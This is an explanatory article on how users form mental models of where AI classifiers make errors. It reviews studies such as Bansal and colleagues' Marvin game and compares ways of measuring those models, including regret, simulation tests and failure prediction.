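# Users' mental models of where an AI fails, and whether explanations improve them

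## What is a mental model of an AI's errors, and why does reliance depend on it?

A mental model of an AI system is a user's set of beliefs about what it can do, how it arrives at its answers, and which cases it gets wrong. Psychologists and engineers studied such beliefs in people who used calculators, flew aircraft or ran process plants before researchers applied the idea to machine learning. They studied them because a person who works with an imperfect machine has to judge when to leave it alone and when to step in, and that judgement usually depends on some idea of where the machine fails.

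### Accepting and overriding

Research on AI systems often studies this judgement in a simple setting that Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call AI-advised human decision making. In each round, the environment supplies an input *x*, and the AI recommends an action *h*(*x*), which may be wrong. The person sees both and either accepts the recommendation or overrides it. The environment then returns a reward that depends on the person's decision, the best action (unknown to the person when deciding), and penalties for things such as time spent. The team's performance is the sum of these rewards over many rounds. In the running case, a doctor decides whether to place a patient who is about to leave hospital in an expensive follow-up programme. The input is the patient's record, and a classifier advises her by predicting whether the patient will be back in hospital within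 30 days.

Real work is often more complicated. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the accept-or-override scheme leaves out cases where advice shifts a person's opinion without settling it. The reward may also come late or carry little information. If the doctor enrols a patient and the patient stays well, she can't tell whether the programme worked or the patient was never at risk.

In this setting, the *error boundary* of an AI is a function *f*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) → {true, false}, which is true when the AI's answer *h*(*x*) to input *x* is correct and false otherwise. The user's *mental model* of that boundary is another function, *m*(*x*′) → {true, false}, which is true when she trusts the AI on that input. Here *x*′ includes only the features she can see. A richer mental model would give a probability instead of a yes or no. It might also depend on the AI's answer and its stated confidence,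 since an AI may be reliable when it answers "low risk" and much less so when it answers "high risk".

The error boundary differs from the decision boundary, which divides cases by the answer the AI gives. Suppose the classifier recommends the programme for every patient over 70 and for nobody else. A doctor who has worked out this decision boundary can predict every recommendation, but she still does not know which ones are wrong, because that depends on what happens to the patients. If the hospital changes its discharge practice, the error boundary can move even though the classifier has not changed. A colleague may know only that the AI is unreliable for young patients with low blood pressure, and not what rule it follows. His knowledge is more useful for deciding when to override the AI. Tests of a user's mental model differ in which boundary they cover.

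### How it works and when it fails

Bansal and colleagues separate two questions a user might be able to answer: "How does the system work?" and "When does the system err?" Older work on mental models gives some reason to think people can answer the second without knowing much about how the system works.

Norman (1983), in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, distinguishes the system a person uses, the conceptual model a designer or teacher creates to represent it accurately, and the mental model the user has of it. Mental models, he writes, "need not be technically accurate (and usually are not), but they must be functional". They are incomplete, and people forget parts of them and confuse the rules for similar devices. Norman watched experienced calculator users solve arithmetic problems while thinking aloud. They pressed the clear key several times, whether or not the machine needed it,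 and explained that a press sometimes fails to register or that several registers had to be cleared. These explanations were often wrong for the calculator they were using, but the habit gave correct sums on every machine they owned and spared them from remembering which ones needed the extra presses.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that a calculator is very unlike a person, since it is superhuman at arithmetic and incapable of language. People still rely on it without hesitation, they note, because it behaves as people expect. Norman's calculator users did hesitate over the clear keys, because they could not predict what those keys would erase.

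Evidence linking belief to reliance comes mainly from research on automation in aviation, shipping and industry. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews this research and treats trust as an attitude that guides reliance, a behaviour, without fully determining it. Misuse is relying on automation where one should not. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Lee and See recommend appropriate trust rather than more trust, meaning that a person's trust should match the machine's overall capability (calibration) and vary with the function and situation (specificity).

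That second requirement is close to what Bansal and colleagues mean by knowing the error boundary. The evidence in the review supports it. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand, presumably because they could work around it.

Lee and See distinguish performance information (what the automation does) from process information (how it operates), and argue that people can estimate performance from process. That is plausible where the mechanism makes the failures obvious, but the inference can fail. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) showed 48 people a video about an AI writing assistant before they wrote a cover letter with it. One version covered only how to use the assistant, and the other also explained how it works. The researchers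 had planted grammatical errors in some of the assistant's suggestions. People who saw the fuller video understood the system better but produced letters with more errors. The sample is small and a pilot with eight people pointed the other way, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that an accurate account of how a system works may not help users know which of its outputs to check.

### What knowing the boundary is worth

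Suppose an AI is right on 80% of cases, and the 20% it gets wrong are exactly the elderly patients with high blood pressure, so a user could in principle pick them out. The user alone is right 85% of the time, both on those patients and on the rest.

| What the user does | Correct answers from the AI | Correct answers from the user | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80% | 0% | 80% |
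| Ignores the AI | 0% | 85% | 85% |
| Overrides exactly the bad fifth | 80% | 17% | 97% |
| Overrides the bad fifth and another fifth | 60% | 34% | 94% |
| Overrides only half of the bad fifth | 80% | 8.5% | 88.5% |

A user who knows only that the AI is right 80% of the time has perfectly calibrated trust, but the best she can do is ignore the AI and score 85% on her own. Raising her score to 97% depends entirely on knowing where the AI's errors are.

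The last two rows show the two ways a mental model can be partly right. The user at 94% has an *over-generalised* model. She has noticed that the AI makes mistakes on elderly patients and overrides it on all of them, including those with normal blood pressure, whom it gets right. The user at 88.5% has an *over-fitted* model. She has noticed mistakes only on, for example, elderly women with high blood pressure, and still trusts the AI on the men. Both terms come from Bansal and colleagues. In their game, a simulated AI failed on all small circles, but one player over-fitted at first and learned to override it only on the red ones.

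The two faults do not cost the same. Let *a* be the share of all cases on which the user overrides a correct answer, and *b* the share on which she accepts a wrong one. Then

team accuracy = 0.97 − 0.15*a* − 0.85*b*.

A needless override does harm only when the user herself gets the case wrong, which happens 15% of the time. Accepting a wrong answer loses the 85% chance that she would have got it right. Each wrong answer accepted through over-fitting therefore lowers expected accuracy between five and six times as much as a needless override. A user who spots less than about 30% of the fifth of cases the AI gets wrong does worse with the AI than she would alone. A user who fixes on the wrong feature, and overrides one fifth of all cases where the AI is right while accepting the fifth where it is wrong, ends at 77% accuracy, below the user who accepts everything. Excess caution seems to do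 little harm, but the formula leaves out effort. The over-generalised user works out twice as many cases herself as the user who knows the boundary.

Over-fitting leads to over-reliance, and over-generalising leads to under-reliance. Definitions of both vary. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, defines over-reliance as dropping a correct answer for incorrect AI advice, and under-reliance as failing to adopt correct advice. Over-reliance occurred in 1.7% of the cases where teams had started out right, and under-reliance in 3.9% of the cases where the AI could have helped them. But under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one AI had confirmed a team's wrong answer.

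The gain in the example depends on two assumptions. The first is that there are more than two possible answers. With only two, a user who knew the boundary could reverse the AI's answer on the bad fifth and be right every time. The second is that her own mistakes fall evenly across cases. If they all fell on the AI's bad fifth, she would be right on only a quarter of those cases, and a perfect mental model would give the team 85%, the same as she manages alone. If none of them did, it would give 100%. Knowing where the AI fails therefore helps most when the user is good at those cases. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that when the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, the person can find strategies that guarantee an improvement in expected utility.

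### When the user cannot see the boundary

In the example, the user could see which fifth of the cases the AI handled badly. Often users can't, because the AI uses features they don't see. Bansal and colleagues call this representation mismatch. Cases that differ for the AI look the same to the user, who then cannot understand why the AI succeeds on one and fails on the next.

Suppose the AI's errors depend on a laboratory value that never reaches the doctor's screen. She can learn only that the errors fall among elderly patients, who make up two fifths of the cases, and that the AI is right half the time in this group. She is right 85% of the time, so she should override the AI on all of them, and the team scores 94%. The over-generalised user did the same, but more experience could have corrected her mistake, whereas here nobody could do better with the information on the screen. Bansal,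 Nushi and colleagues (2019) write in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that a perfect mental model could bring the highest team performance, and they define that model over the full input *x*. The highest achievable performance may be lower when the model is defined over only the visible features *x*′.

The case also shows a problem with the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to accept the AI's answer when it is right and override it when it is wrong. By that definition, the doctor fails on half of the elderly patients, although her policy is sound. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that the term has become overloaded and propose splitting it into outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance.

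The mismatch can also favour the user. A doctor may know that a patient does not take his medication when the electronic record doesn't mention it. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) uses the word "unobservables" for features that influence the outcome but are not available to the model. A user who knows about such features may be able to anticipate the AI's errors.

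### When the answer is cheap to check

Users don't need a mental model of an AI's errors when they can easily check each answer. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI highlights a path through a maze. Finding a path may take an exhaustive search, but the user can check the highlighted one by following it. If she could spot every wrong answer this way in the worked example, she would reach 97% without knowing where the AI tends to fail. Even in a maze, though, a highlighted path that runs through a wall does not prove that there is no other way out. Most of the tasks that researchers have studied are harder to check. Nobody can look at a forecast that a prisoner will reoffend, or a verdict that a hotel review is fake, and see at once whether it is correct. When checking is possible but slow, a mental model helps the user decide which answers to check.

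When checking an AI's answers takes a lot of time or effort, developers often offer explanations, hoping users will learn from them when to trust the system. A local explanation shows why the model gave one answer, for instance by highlighting the words that counted most towards calling a review fake. A global explanation summarizes how the model behaves across all cases. Bansal and colleagues note that an explanation may describe how a system works without showing when it will fail, and that studying one can take as long as solving the task from scratch. They suggest explaining the error boundary itself, so that users can learn and remember the conditions under which the AI goes wrong.

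## How can a user's mental model be measured?

Whether an explanation of where an AI fails helps a user depends on what she believes about the AI before and after reading it. Researchers can't observe those beliefs directly, so they infer them from her choices, what she says, how well she predicts the AI's behavior, or how well she and the AI perform together. A user can appear well informed on one measure and ignorant on another.

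### Choices scored against the best policy

Bansal and colleagues designed their game so that a player's choices would reveal her mental model. Objects pass along an assembly line, and a simulated AI called Marvin advises her whether each one is defective. She can accept the advice or press a button that works out the right answer. Accepting correct advice earns 4 cents, accepting wrong advice costs 16, and the button earns nothing. The rule for defects is random, so she can't learn to spot them herself and can earn a high score only by learning when Marvin is wrong.

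The measure is *regret*, the reward an ideal player who knows Marvin's error boundary would earn minus the reward the actual player earned. Accepting wrong advice gives a regret of 16 cents, and pressing the button when Marvin was right gives a regret of 4 cents.

Regret reflects what people do when money is at stake, but very different beliefs can produce the same figure. Suppose Marvin is right 80% of the time. A player who trusts Marvin completely and always accepts has an average regret of 3.2 cents a round (a fifth of 16), and so does a player who doesn't trust Marvin at all and always presses the button (four fifths of 4). Researchers can tell these players apart by counting needless overrides and wrong acceptances separately. Attitudes to risk are harder to separate from beliefs. With these payoffs, accepting is worthwhile on average only when Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right,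 but a player who hates losing money may press the button even when she thinks the chance is 90%.

Regret also depends on what the ideal player knows. The doctor whose screen lacked the decisive laboratory value could reach 94% at best. If the ideal player knows every error and reaches 97%, her regret would be at least three points, however much experience she had.

In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) used regret to measure users' mental models of a speech translation system, Whisper. Participants heard French sentences, read the English translations and chose which ones to send to a professional translator. A separate system then used the finished passage to answer a multiple-choice question, so participants could not rely on general knowledge. A correct answer earned 12 points, minus a share for each sentence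 sent, so with four sentences, sending one left 9 points and sending two left 6. Participants lost 6 points if they missed an error that led to a wrong answer. Among the 13 participants with only basic French, regret rose over the session because they sent more and more sentences to avoid this penalty. A measure that did not deduct points for sending sentences would have missed this.

### What users say about the errors

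Researchers can also ask users to write down when the AI fails, then code the answers as correct, partly correct, unsure or wrong. If the AI fails on elderly patients with high blood pressure, "elderly patients" is partly correct and "young patients" is wrong. These answers can show how a mental model is mistaken, for instance that it is over-generalised, which is hard to tell from a score.

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), crowd workers answered selected questions with an AI's help, then wrote lessons on whether to trust it on similar questions and what those questions had in common. About half correctly identified where the AI made its errors.

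Written accounts depend on users being able to put what they know into words. Norman's calculator users, whose habits were sounder than their reasons for them, would have done badly on such a test. Conversely, a user may write down the right rule and then forget it, or fail to notice that it applies to a new case.

Questions with fixed answers are easier to score but also easier to get right by accident. In the experiment in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), an AI helped people judge whether blood vessels in a video were flowing or stalled. Afterwards, 72% of the users disagreed or were unsure when asked if they knew what types of errors it made. The researchers also asked whether it erred more on stalled vessels, more on flowing ones, or equally on both. Of the 19 users whose assistant had balanced errors, 12 correctly chose "equally". But 21 of the 33 users whose assistant was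 better on one type of vessel than the other also chose it, so people seem to choose "equally" when they don't know.

A questionnaire can at least separate some of the reasons a user might not know where an AI fails. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), players of a game with two AI advisers had to say whether each had given a completely incorrect suggestion, and could answer that they were not sure or had not paid attention to the advice. Players then answered open questions about whether following a suggestion exactly would have made them do worse.

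### Estimates of accuracy by topic

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) measured mental models by asking people to estimate scores. Its 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was either another person or an AI (a language model of the time, such as UnifiedQA). They could earn a bonus for accurate estimates of the partner's score. A third of them never learned the partner's actual scores, so their estimates reflect what people expect of an AI before seeing its results.

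These estimates measure a user's beliefs separately from her skill and her willingness to take risks, but they are coarse. Someone who correctly expects the AI to answer 9 out of 12 mathematics questions correctly may have no idea which three it will miss. The researcher also chooses the topics, so if the AI's errors depend on how a question is worded, estimates by topic will not show whether users have noticed.

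### Predicting the AI's answers

Much of the research on explanations measures understanding by asking people to predict what a model will do. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three ways to evaluate an explanation: with real users on real tasks, with people on simplified tasks, and without people, using a formal proxy such as the size of a decision tree. The simplified tasks include two simulation tests. In *forward simulation*, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, she receives an input, the model's output and an explanation, and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Later researchers usually use a variant in which they change the input themselves and ask for the new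 output.

The usual score for an explanation is

effect = prediction accuracy with the explanation − prediction accuracy without it.

Hase and Bansal (2020) ran a careful forward test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Participants studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the output on the same new inputs again. The explained examples have to differ from the test inputs because some explanations reveal the model's output. For example, LIME, a method that lists the features that weighed most in a prediction, also shows the predicted output.

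Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations, but participants were also seeing the examples and taking the test for the second time. A control group that repeated both without explanations would show how much the repetition helps. Their test also depends on memory, since participants could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned.

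Forward simulation has a larger problem when the AI is usually right. Suppose the AI is right on 90 of 100 questions with two possible answers each, and two people know all the correct answers. The first assumes the AI does too. The second foresees 6 of its 10 errors but wrongly expects an error on 9 of the other 90 questions. The first person predicts 90 of the AI's answers correctly and the second only 87, although the second has a better idea of where the AI fails.

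| Predictor | Correct predictions where the AI is right | Correct predictions where the AI is wrong | Score on the 100 questions | Score if the AI is wrong on half the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the AI is always right | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 50% |
| Knows roughly where it fails | 81 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 87% | 75% |

The first person scores 90% and knows nothing about the AI's errors. The second knows a good deal about them and scores less.

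Subtracting the score without explanations does not solve the problem. A user might be right 85% of the time, make mistakes unrelated to the AI's, and expect the AI to agree with her. She would then predict its answer correctly 78% of the time, since both are right 76.5% of the time and both are wrong 1.5% of the time. If the explanations teach her the subject so well that she stops making mistakes, her score rises to 90%, which is the AI's own accuracy. The subtraction then shows a 12-point gain from the explanations, although she still can't say where the AI fails.

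One remedy is to balance the test set. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so a participant who always gives the correct label scores only 50%, and they made sure participants understood this. The drawback is that the model is wrong on half the test, far more often than in normal use, and participants who know that may look for errors they would not otherwise suspect.

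If researchers score participants' predictions on the failures separately, the test can keep the AI's normal error rate. They also need to score predictions on the questions the AI gets right, since someone who predicts an error every time gets all the failures right and everything else wrong. The test also needs many more questions, because a participant who answers 20 questions about an AI that is right 90% of the time will see about two failures.

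### Predicting how an answer will change

Counterfactual simulation tests whether a user understands what a model's answer depends on. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor sees a passage, a question about it and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The predictor does this once without an explanation of the original answer and once with it. Hase and Bansal instead changed the inputs so that the model's prediction stayed the same half the time, so someone who always predicted no change would be right 50% of the time.

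The changed inputs can be odd, such as an altered film review in Hase and Bansal's study that read "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." Hase and Bansal accept that no real review would use such words, but argue that the model will still respond to such inputs and that its behaviour on them is worth knowing. A score on such sentences is less informative for a user who needs to know how the model handles ordinary reviews.

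People may also disagree about whether an explanation implies any answer. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), some annotators thought an explanation comparing two animals' lifespans implied how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Others disagreed, because the explanation gave no lifespan for either animal. The researchers therefore told annotators to make a prediction only if the explanation logically entailed one. *Simulation precision* is the share of these predictions that match the model's output. This makes the task clearer, but an explanation that applies to very few cases can score highly. Hase and Bansal required participants to predict every case for this reason.

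Both kinds of simulation mainly test how well a user knows the AI's decision boundary, so a user can score well without knowing which of the AI's answers are wrong.

### Predicting failures

The most direct test of the error boundary is to show a user a case and ask whether the AI will get it right. She does not need to know the correct answer or which wrong answer the AI will give. The colleague who knows only that the classifier is unreliable for young patients with low blood pressure would do well on this test but might do badly on forward simulation. A user who says "right" every time still scores 90% if the AI is right 90% of the time, and the same remedies apply.

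For longer outputs, researchers first have to decide what counts as a failure. They could compare users' ratings of translations with an automatic quality score, but Han and colleagues object that such scores may penalise small faults of style and overlook errors that matter to the reader. So they judged each translation by whether it still led to the right answer.

### Team performance and real decisions

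The accuracy that a person and an AI reach together is what most people who deploy such systems care about, but it is an indirect measure of a mental model. Mozannar and colleagues write the final decision as

*M*(*Z*, *A*) = the AI's answer if *r*(*Z*, *A*) = 1, and *h*(*Z*, *A*) otherwise.

Here *Z* is what the person sees of the case and *A* is the AI's message. The function *r* is her rule for when to rely on the AI, which they treat as her mental model, and *h* is the answer she would give on her own. Team performance depends on both *r* and *h*. In the earlier example, the user who overrode the AI on exactly the fifth of cases where it did badly reached 97% accuracy. If her own accuracy rose from 85% to 95%, the team would reach 99% even though her mental model had not changed.

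The formula also shows why a user who predicts the AI well may not make better decisions. She should rely on the AI whenever her own answer would be at least as likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI is right on 40% of a certain kind of four-option question, and she is right on 30%. She may correctly predict that the AI will probably fail, but she should still accept its answer because hers is more likely to be wrong. Bansal and colleagues' game avoids this complication by giving every player a button that always gives the right answer.

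Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared a proxy task with a real one in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. Participants saw pictures of 24 meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. In the proxy task, 183 people who knew the true fat content predicted the AI's decision. In the real task, 102 other people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation. Some explanations showed four meals that the AI classed as similar, and others listed the ingredients it had recognised.

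In the proxy task, accuracy was 64% with either kind of explanation. Always giving the true answer would have scored about 75%. In the real task, overall accuracy did not differ significantly either, but when the AI was wrong, people were right 63% of the time with the similar meals and 48% with the ingredients. People's preferences did not match their performance. Most preferred the similar meals in the proxy task, but in the real task most preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, which left them worse at catching the AI's errors. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that people who rated an explanation highly predicted the model better afterward.

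Buçinca and colleagues think attention explains the difference. People have to attend to an AI to predict its decision, but when making their own decisions they can save effort by skipping the explanation and accepting the recommendation. When the researchers asked 11 more people to think aloud during the real task, 8 preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them study the explanations more closely. Attention may not fully explain the difference, since people in the proxy task also knew the true fat content, which those making the real decisions had to judge. The main results held when the researchers repeated both experiments.

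## Which patterns of error are easy to learn?

Two AI systems can make equally many mistakes, but users may find it easier to learn where one of them fails. A doctor can learn to recognise the cases a system gets wrong if it errs only on elderly patients with high blood pressure, but if it errs on one patient in five and those patients have nothing visible in common, she can learn only its error rate. Most real systems fall somewhere in between. Bansal and colleagues used their Marvin game to find out which properties of an error boundary make it easier or harder to learn.

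### The rules of the game

The objects on Marvin's assembly line differ in features such as colour, shape and size. Marvin's errors follow a hidden rule based on those features. For example, it might be wrong on every red square. The player has to work out the rule.

The 80% threshold for accepting Marvin's advice comes from the payoffs. If the chance that Marvin is right about an object is *p*, accepting earns on average

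4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents.

This is more than the button earns only when *p* is above 0.8, so the player needs to know whether each object's probability is above 80%, but not the exact figure. Bansal and colleagues made the penalty four times the reward to imitate high-stakes decisions.

They hired 25 workers per condition on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them about $20 an hour on average. Between conditions, they varied the rule for Marvin's errors or the number of features. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues used the same game in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* to study what happens when a new version replaces the AI.

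### Short rules and long ones

An error boundary is *parsimonious* if it has a short description. To measure this, Bansal and colleagues wrote every boundary in the same logical form. A single condition, such as "age = old", is a *literal*. Literals joined by "and" form a *conjunction*. A boundary is one or more conjunctions joined by "or". "Old patients with high blood pressure" is one conjunction with two literals. "Old patients with high blood pressure, or young patients with low blood pressure" is two conjunctions with two literals each, so it is less parsimonious. A real model's error boundary can have any shape, but this form let them increase the complexity one step at a time.

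Marvin erred on one type of object, such as red squares, in one condition and on two types, such as red squares and small circles, in another. Some features are more noticeable than others, so different players got rules of the same form with different features, such as blue circles instead of red squares. Players earned more when Marvin erred on only one type of object.

A longer rule gives players more possibilities to consider. With three features that each take two values, there are 12 possible rules of the "red and square" kind and 66 possible pairs of them. A player who has learned that Marvin fails on red squares may also stop looking for other failures until she loses 16 cents on a small circle, because her rule explains most of what she has seen.

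Part of the drop in earnings could be unrelated to learning. If every combination of colour, shape and size were equally common, red squares would make up a quarter of the objects, and red squares plus small circles half of them. A player who knew the boundary perfectly would earn 3 cents a round with the shorter rule and 2 with the longer one, because Marvin would be wrong more often. Researchers can avoid this by making the objects Marvin gets wrong rarer under the longer rule. Bansal and colleagues conclude that systems with the same accuracy can lead to different team performance, which suggests that they did so.

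The effect of adding literals is harder to interpret. When the rule had a single conjunction, players earned more as the number of literals rose, even though the rule got longer. Bansal and colleagues explain that the errors become more specific. If all combinations are equally common, "red" covers half of the objects, "red and square" a quarter, and "small, red and square" an eighth. Marvin then makes fewer errors, which alone would raise a perfect player's earnings from 2 cents a round to 3 and then 3.5. If Marvin's error rate had stayed the same, the longer rule would probably be harder to find, since a player can get it partly right in more ways. The result is therefore weak evidence that people learn longer rules more easily, but it does show that a narrow group of errors can be good for the team even when its description is long.

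### How many features there are to consider

*Dimensionality* is the number of features that define each case. It is a property of the task, not the error boundary, but it affects how hard the boundary is to find. In the game, team performance generally fell as the number of visible features rose. If each feature has two values, the rule "red and square" is one of 12 candidates of the same form when there are three features, one of 40 when there are five, and one of 180 when there are ten. The rule stays the same length, but the player has to rule out many more alternatives.

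Designers often add features to make a model more accurate. Bansal and colleagues recommend removing features that are irrelevant to both the machine and the person. For each remaining feature, they recommend weighing how much it improves the model's accuracy against how much it makes users' mental models less accurate.

Hiding a feature from users is riskier when the AI's errors depend on it, because those errors can become harder to predict. The doctor who could not see the decisive laboratory value had one fewer feature to consider, but the AI's errors among her elderly patients looked random to her.

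### Errors that follow a rule only some of the time

An error boundary is *stochastic* to the extent that errors depart from any rule the user could state. Suppose the rule is that the AI errs on young patients with low blood pressure. If the AI is wrong on all of these patients and right on everyone else, the boundary is not stochastic. If it is wrong on only 90% of them, even a doctor who knows the rule will sometimes expect an error when the AI is right.

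Bansal and colleagues give three reasons this happens in practice. A model may get some cases near its decision boundary wrong because its designers preferred a simpler model that generalises better. The user may not see all the features the model uses. The outcome may also be partly random, or depend on things the model does not capture.

Two probabilities describe how stochastic a rule is: P(err | *f*), the chance of an error when the rule applies, and P(err | not *f*), the chance of an error when it doesn't. The researchers tested four combinations. The boundary is *one-sided* if errors occur only where the rule applies, and *two-sided* if they occur elsewhere too. The last two columns of the table follow from the paper's payoffs but are not in the paper.

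| P(err \| not *f*) | P(err \| *f*) | Type | Average gain from accepting where the rule does not apply | Average gain from accepting where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Not stochastic | 4 cents | −16 cents |
| 0 | 0.85 | One-sided | 4 cents | −13 cents |
| 0 | 0.70 | One-sided | 4 cents | −10 cents |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | Two-sided | 1 cent | −13 cents |

The share of players who chose the best action rose towards 100% over the rounds with the one-sided boundaries, but stayed close to 50% with the two-sided boundary.

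Two-sided errors should be harder to learn from than one-sided errors. When errors occur only where the rule applies, a single error proves that the object belongs to the faulty group. A player who loses 16 cents on a small red circle knows that the rule covers small red circles, and can work out the rest from there. When errors occur on both sides, an error is only partial evidence that the object fits the rule. If a quarter of the objects fit the rule, about 35% of Marvin's two-sided errors would fall outside it. A player who saw Marvin fail on a small red circle and concluded that small red circles belong to the faulty group would have only about a 65% chance of being right. She would need to see several examples of the same type and remember them.

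But players in the two-sided condition also had less reason to use what they had learned. Where the rule does not apply, Marvin is right 85% of the time, so accepting earns 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average instead of 4. If the rule covered the same share of objects, a player with a perfect mental model would earn only a quarter as much as in the one-sided conditions. She would lose very little by pressing the button every time.

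The 1-cent gain is also hard to detect, since 85% is only five points above the break-even point of 80%. A player would need to see about 200 of these objects to be reasonably confident that Marvin's accuracy on them was above 80%. A cautious player who had worked out the rule might therefore still reject Marvin's advice, and Bansal and colleagues' result doesn't distinguish her from a player who never worked it out.

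Caution probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Marvin behaved as the rule predicts 85% of the time, so a player who knew the rule and accepted everything outside it would have made the choice that turned out best in about 85% of rounds. The players did so in about 50%. Even if many of them were only being cautious, their earnings would be poor, and the person who deploys such a system would have the same problem.

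Bansal and colleagues also found that more noise made one-sided boundaries harder. When Marvin erred on 70% of the objects that fit the rule, it was right in more rounds, yet fewer than half of the players trusted it. They interpret this as difficulty learning a correct mental model. The table suggests another interpretation if those rounds involved objects that fit the rule. Accepting Marvin's advice on such an object loses 10 cents on average, so a player is right to always reject it, as was the doctor who could not see the laboratory value, even though 30% of the rejected answers are correct.

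### What the game leaves out

To remove spam, Bansal and colleagues dropped workers whose performance was in the bottom quartile. If they applied the cut within each condition, about 19 of the 25 workers remained. Some of the dropped workers were probably clicking at random, but people who try hard and never find the rule also score low. The curves that climb towards 100% therefore describe people who did reasonably well. More workers may also have tried and failed in hard conditions than in easy ones, in which case the cut hid part of the difference between the conditions. A check that didn't depend on the score, such as a question about the instructions, would have avoided the problem.

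The game also makes learning easier than most real tasks. An object has only a handful of features, all visible at a glance, whereas a doctor reading a patient's record has to decide which of its hundreds of entries might matter before she can look for a rule. Players also learn how their choice turned out immediately after every round. The game is harder in one respect, because players cannot look at an object and see that Marvin's verdict is implausible, as real users can.

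The direction of the effects is still believable, since it makes sense that one rule is easier to learn than two and that exceptions make a rule harder to learn. The size of the effects outside the game is much less certain, and tests on more realistic tasks suggest that people can miss even very simple patterns.

### A simple pattern that users missed

The blood-vessel task in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* comes from Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers judge videos of mouse brains to help Alzheimer's researchers. In the experiment, 58 players judged 40 clips with advice from a simulated AI assistant and saw the correct answer after each one. They then judged another 40 with its advice but without the answers.

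Every player's assistant was right on 75% of the clips, but its errors came in one of three patterns. One version made as many errors on flowing vessels as on stalled ones, another tended to miss stalls, and the third tended to report stalls that weren't there. The percentages below for the reliability of each answer and for wrong advice are calculated from the researchers' counts and rounded shares.

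| Assistant | Right when it answers "flowing" | Right when it answers "stalled" | Wrong advice that users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced errors | 75% | 75% | about 56% |
| Tends to miss stalls | 68% | 92% | about 48% |
| Tends to see too many stalls | 92% | 68% | about 68% |

In Bansal and colleagues' terms, the third assistant's error boundary is about as parsimonious as possible, because a single literal (the answer is "stalled") describes when users should be careful. But the boundary is also two-sided and very stochastic, since the assistant is wrong 32% of the time when it answers "stalled" and 8% of the time when it answers "flowing".

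Over the 80 clips, the two lopsided assistants each made 20 errors, 18 of one kind. Only 9 of the 33 users who had such an assistant and answered the question could say which kind of vessel it got wrong more often. Users couldn't learn much about the errors from the second 40 clips, because they no longer saw the correct answers. They also rated the assistant's overall quality at an average of 2.45 out of 5 after the clips with feedback and 3.32 after the clips without, although its accuracy had not changed.

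The pattern of errors still affected some users' accuracy. Without help, participants correctly identified 75% of the flowing vessels but only 57% of the stalled ones. When the assistant wrongly called a flowing vessel stalled, they could often see that the blood was moving, which probably explains why they rejected wrong advice most often when the assistant reported too many stalls. Among players of middling skill, accuracy rose from 70% to 80% with this assistant. It rose from 66% to 70% with the balanced one and from 68% to 72% with the one that missed stalls, but neither of those gains was statistically significant.

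Some users may have learned a useful habit without being able to describe the assistant's errors. Five said they acted mainly on recommendations of "stalled", and one would replay the clip a few times to see what the assistant had flagged. Nineteen said they consulted or followed the assistant when they were unsure. Users who do this don't need to know where the assistant fails, but they do best if it is good at the cases they find difficult.

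The evidence for this benefit is weak. Only eight players of medium skill had the assistant that saw too many stalls, and across all 58 participants the three assistants did not differ significantly in their effect on accuracy. Still, an AI's errors can be easy to catch for reasons unrelated to parsimony or stochasticity. The Marvin game couldn't have shown this, because its players had no skill of their own to draw on.

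### Short rules that people don't think of

The blood-vessel assistant's errors were noisy, which might explain why so few users recognised the pattern. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) found that people also had trouble with errors that followed strict rules. The study was part of an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Participants played a small custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which two groups of five marines defend a base against waves of three enemies. A player could command both groups or hand one to an AI that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards).

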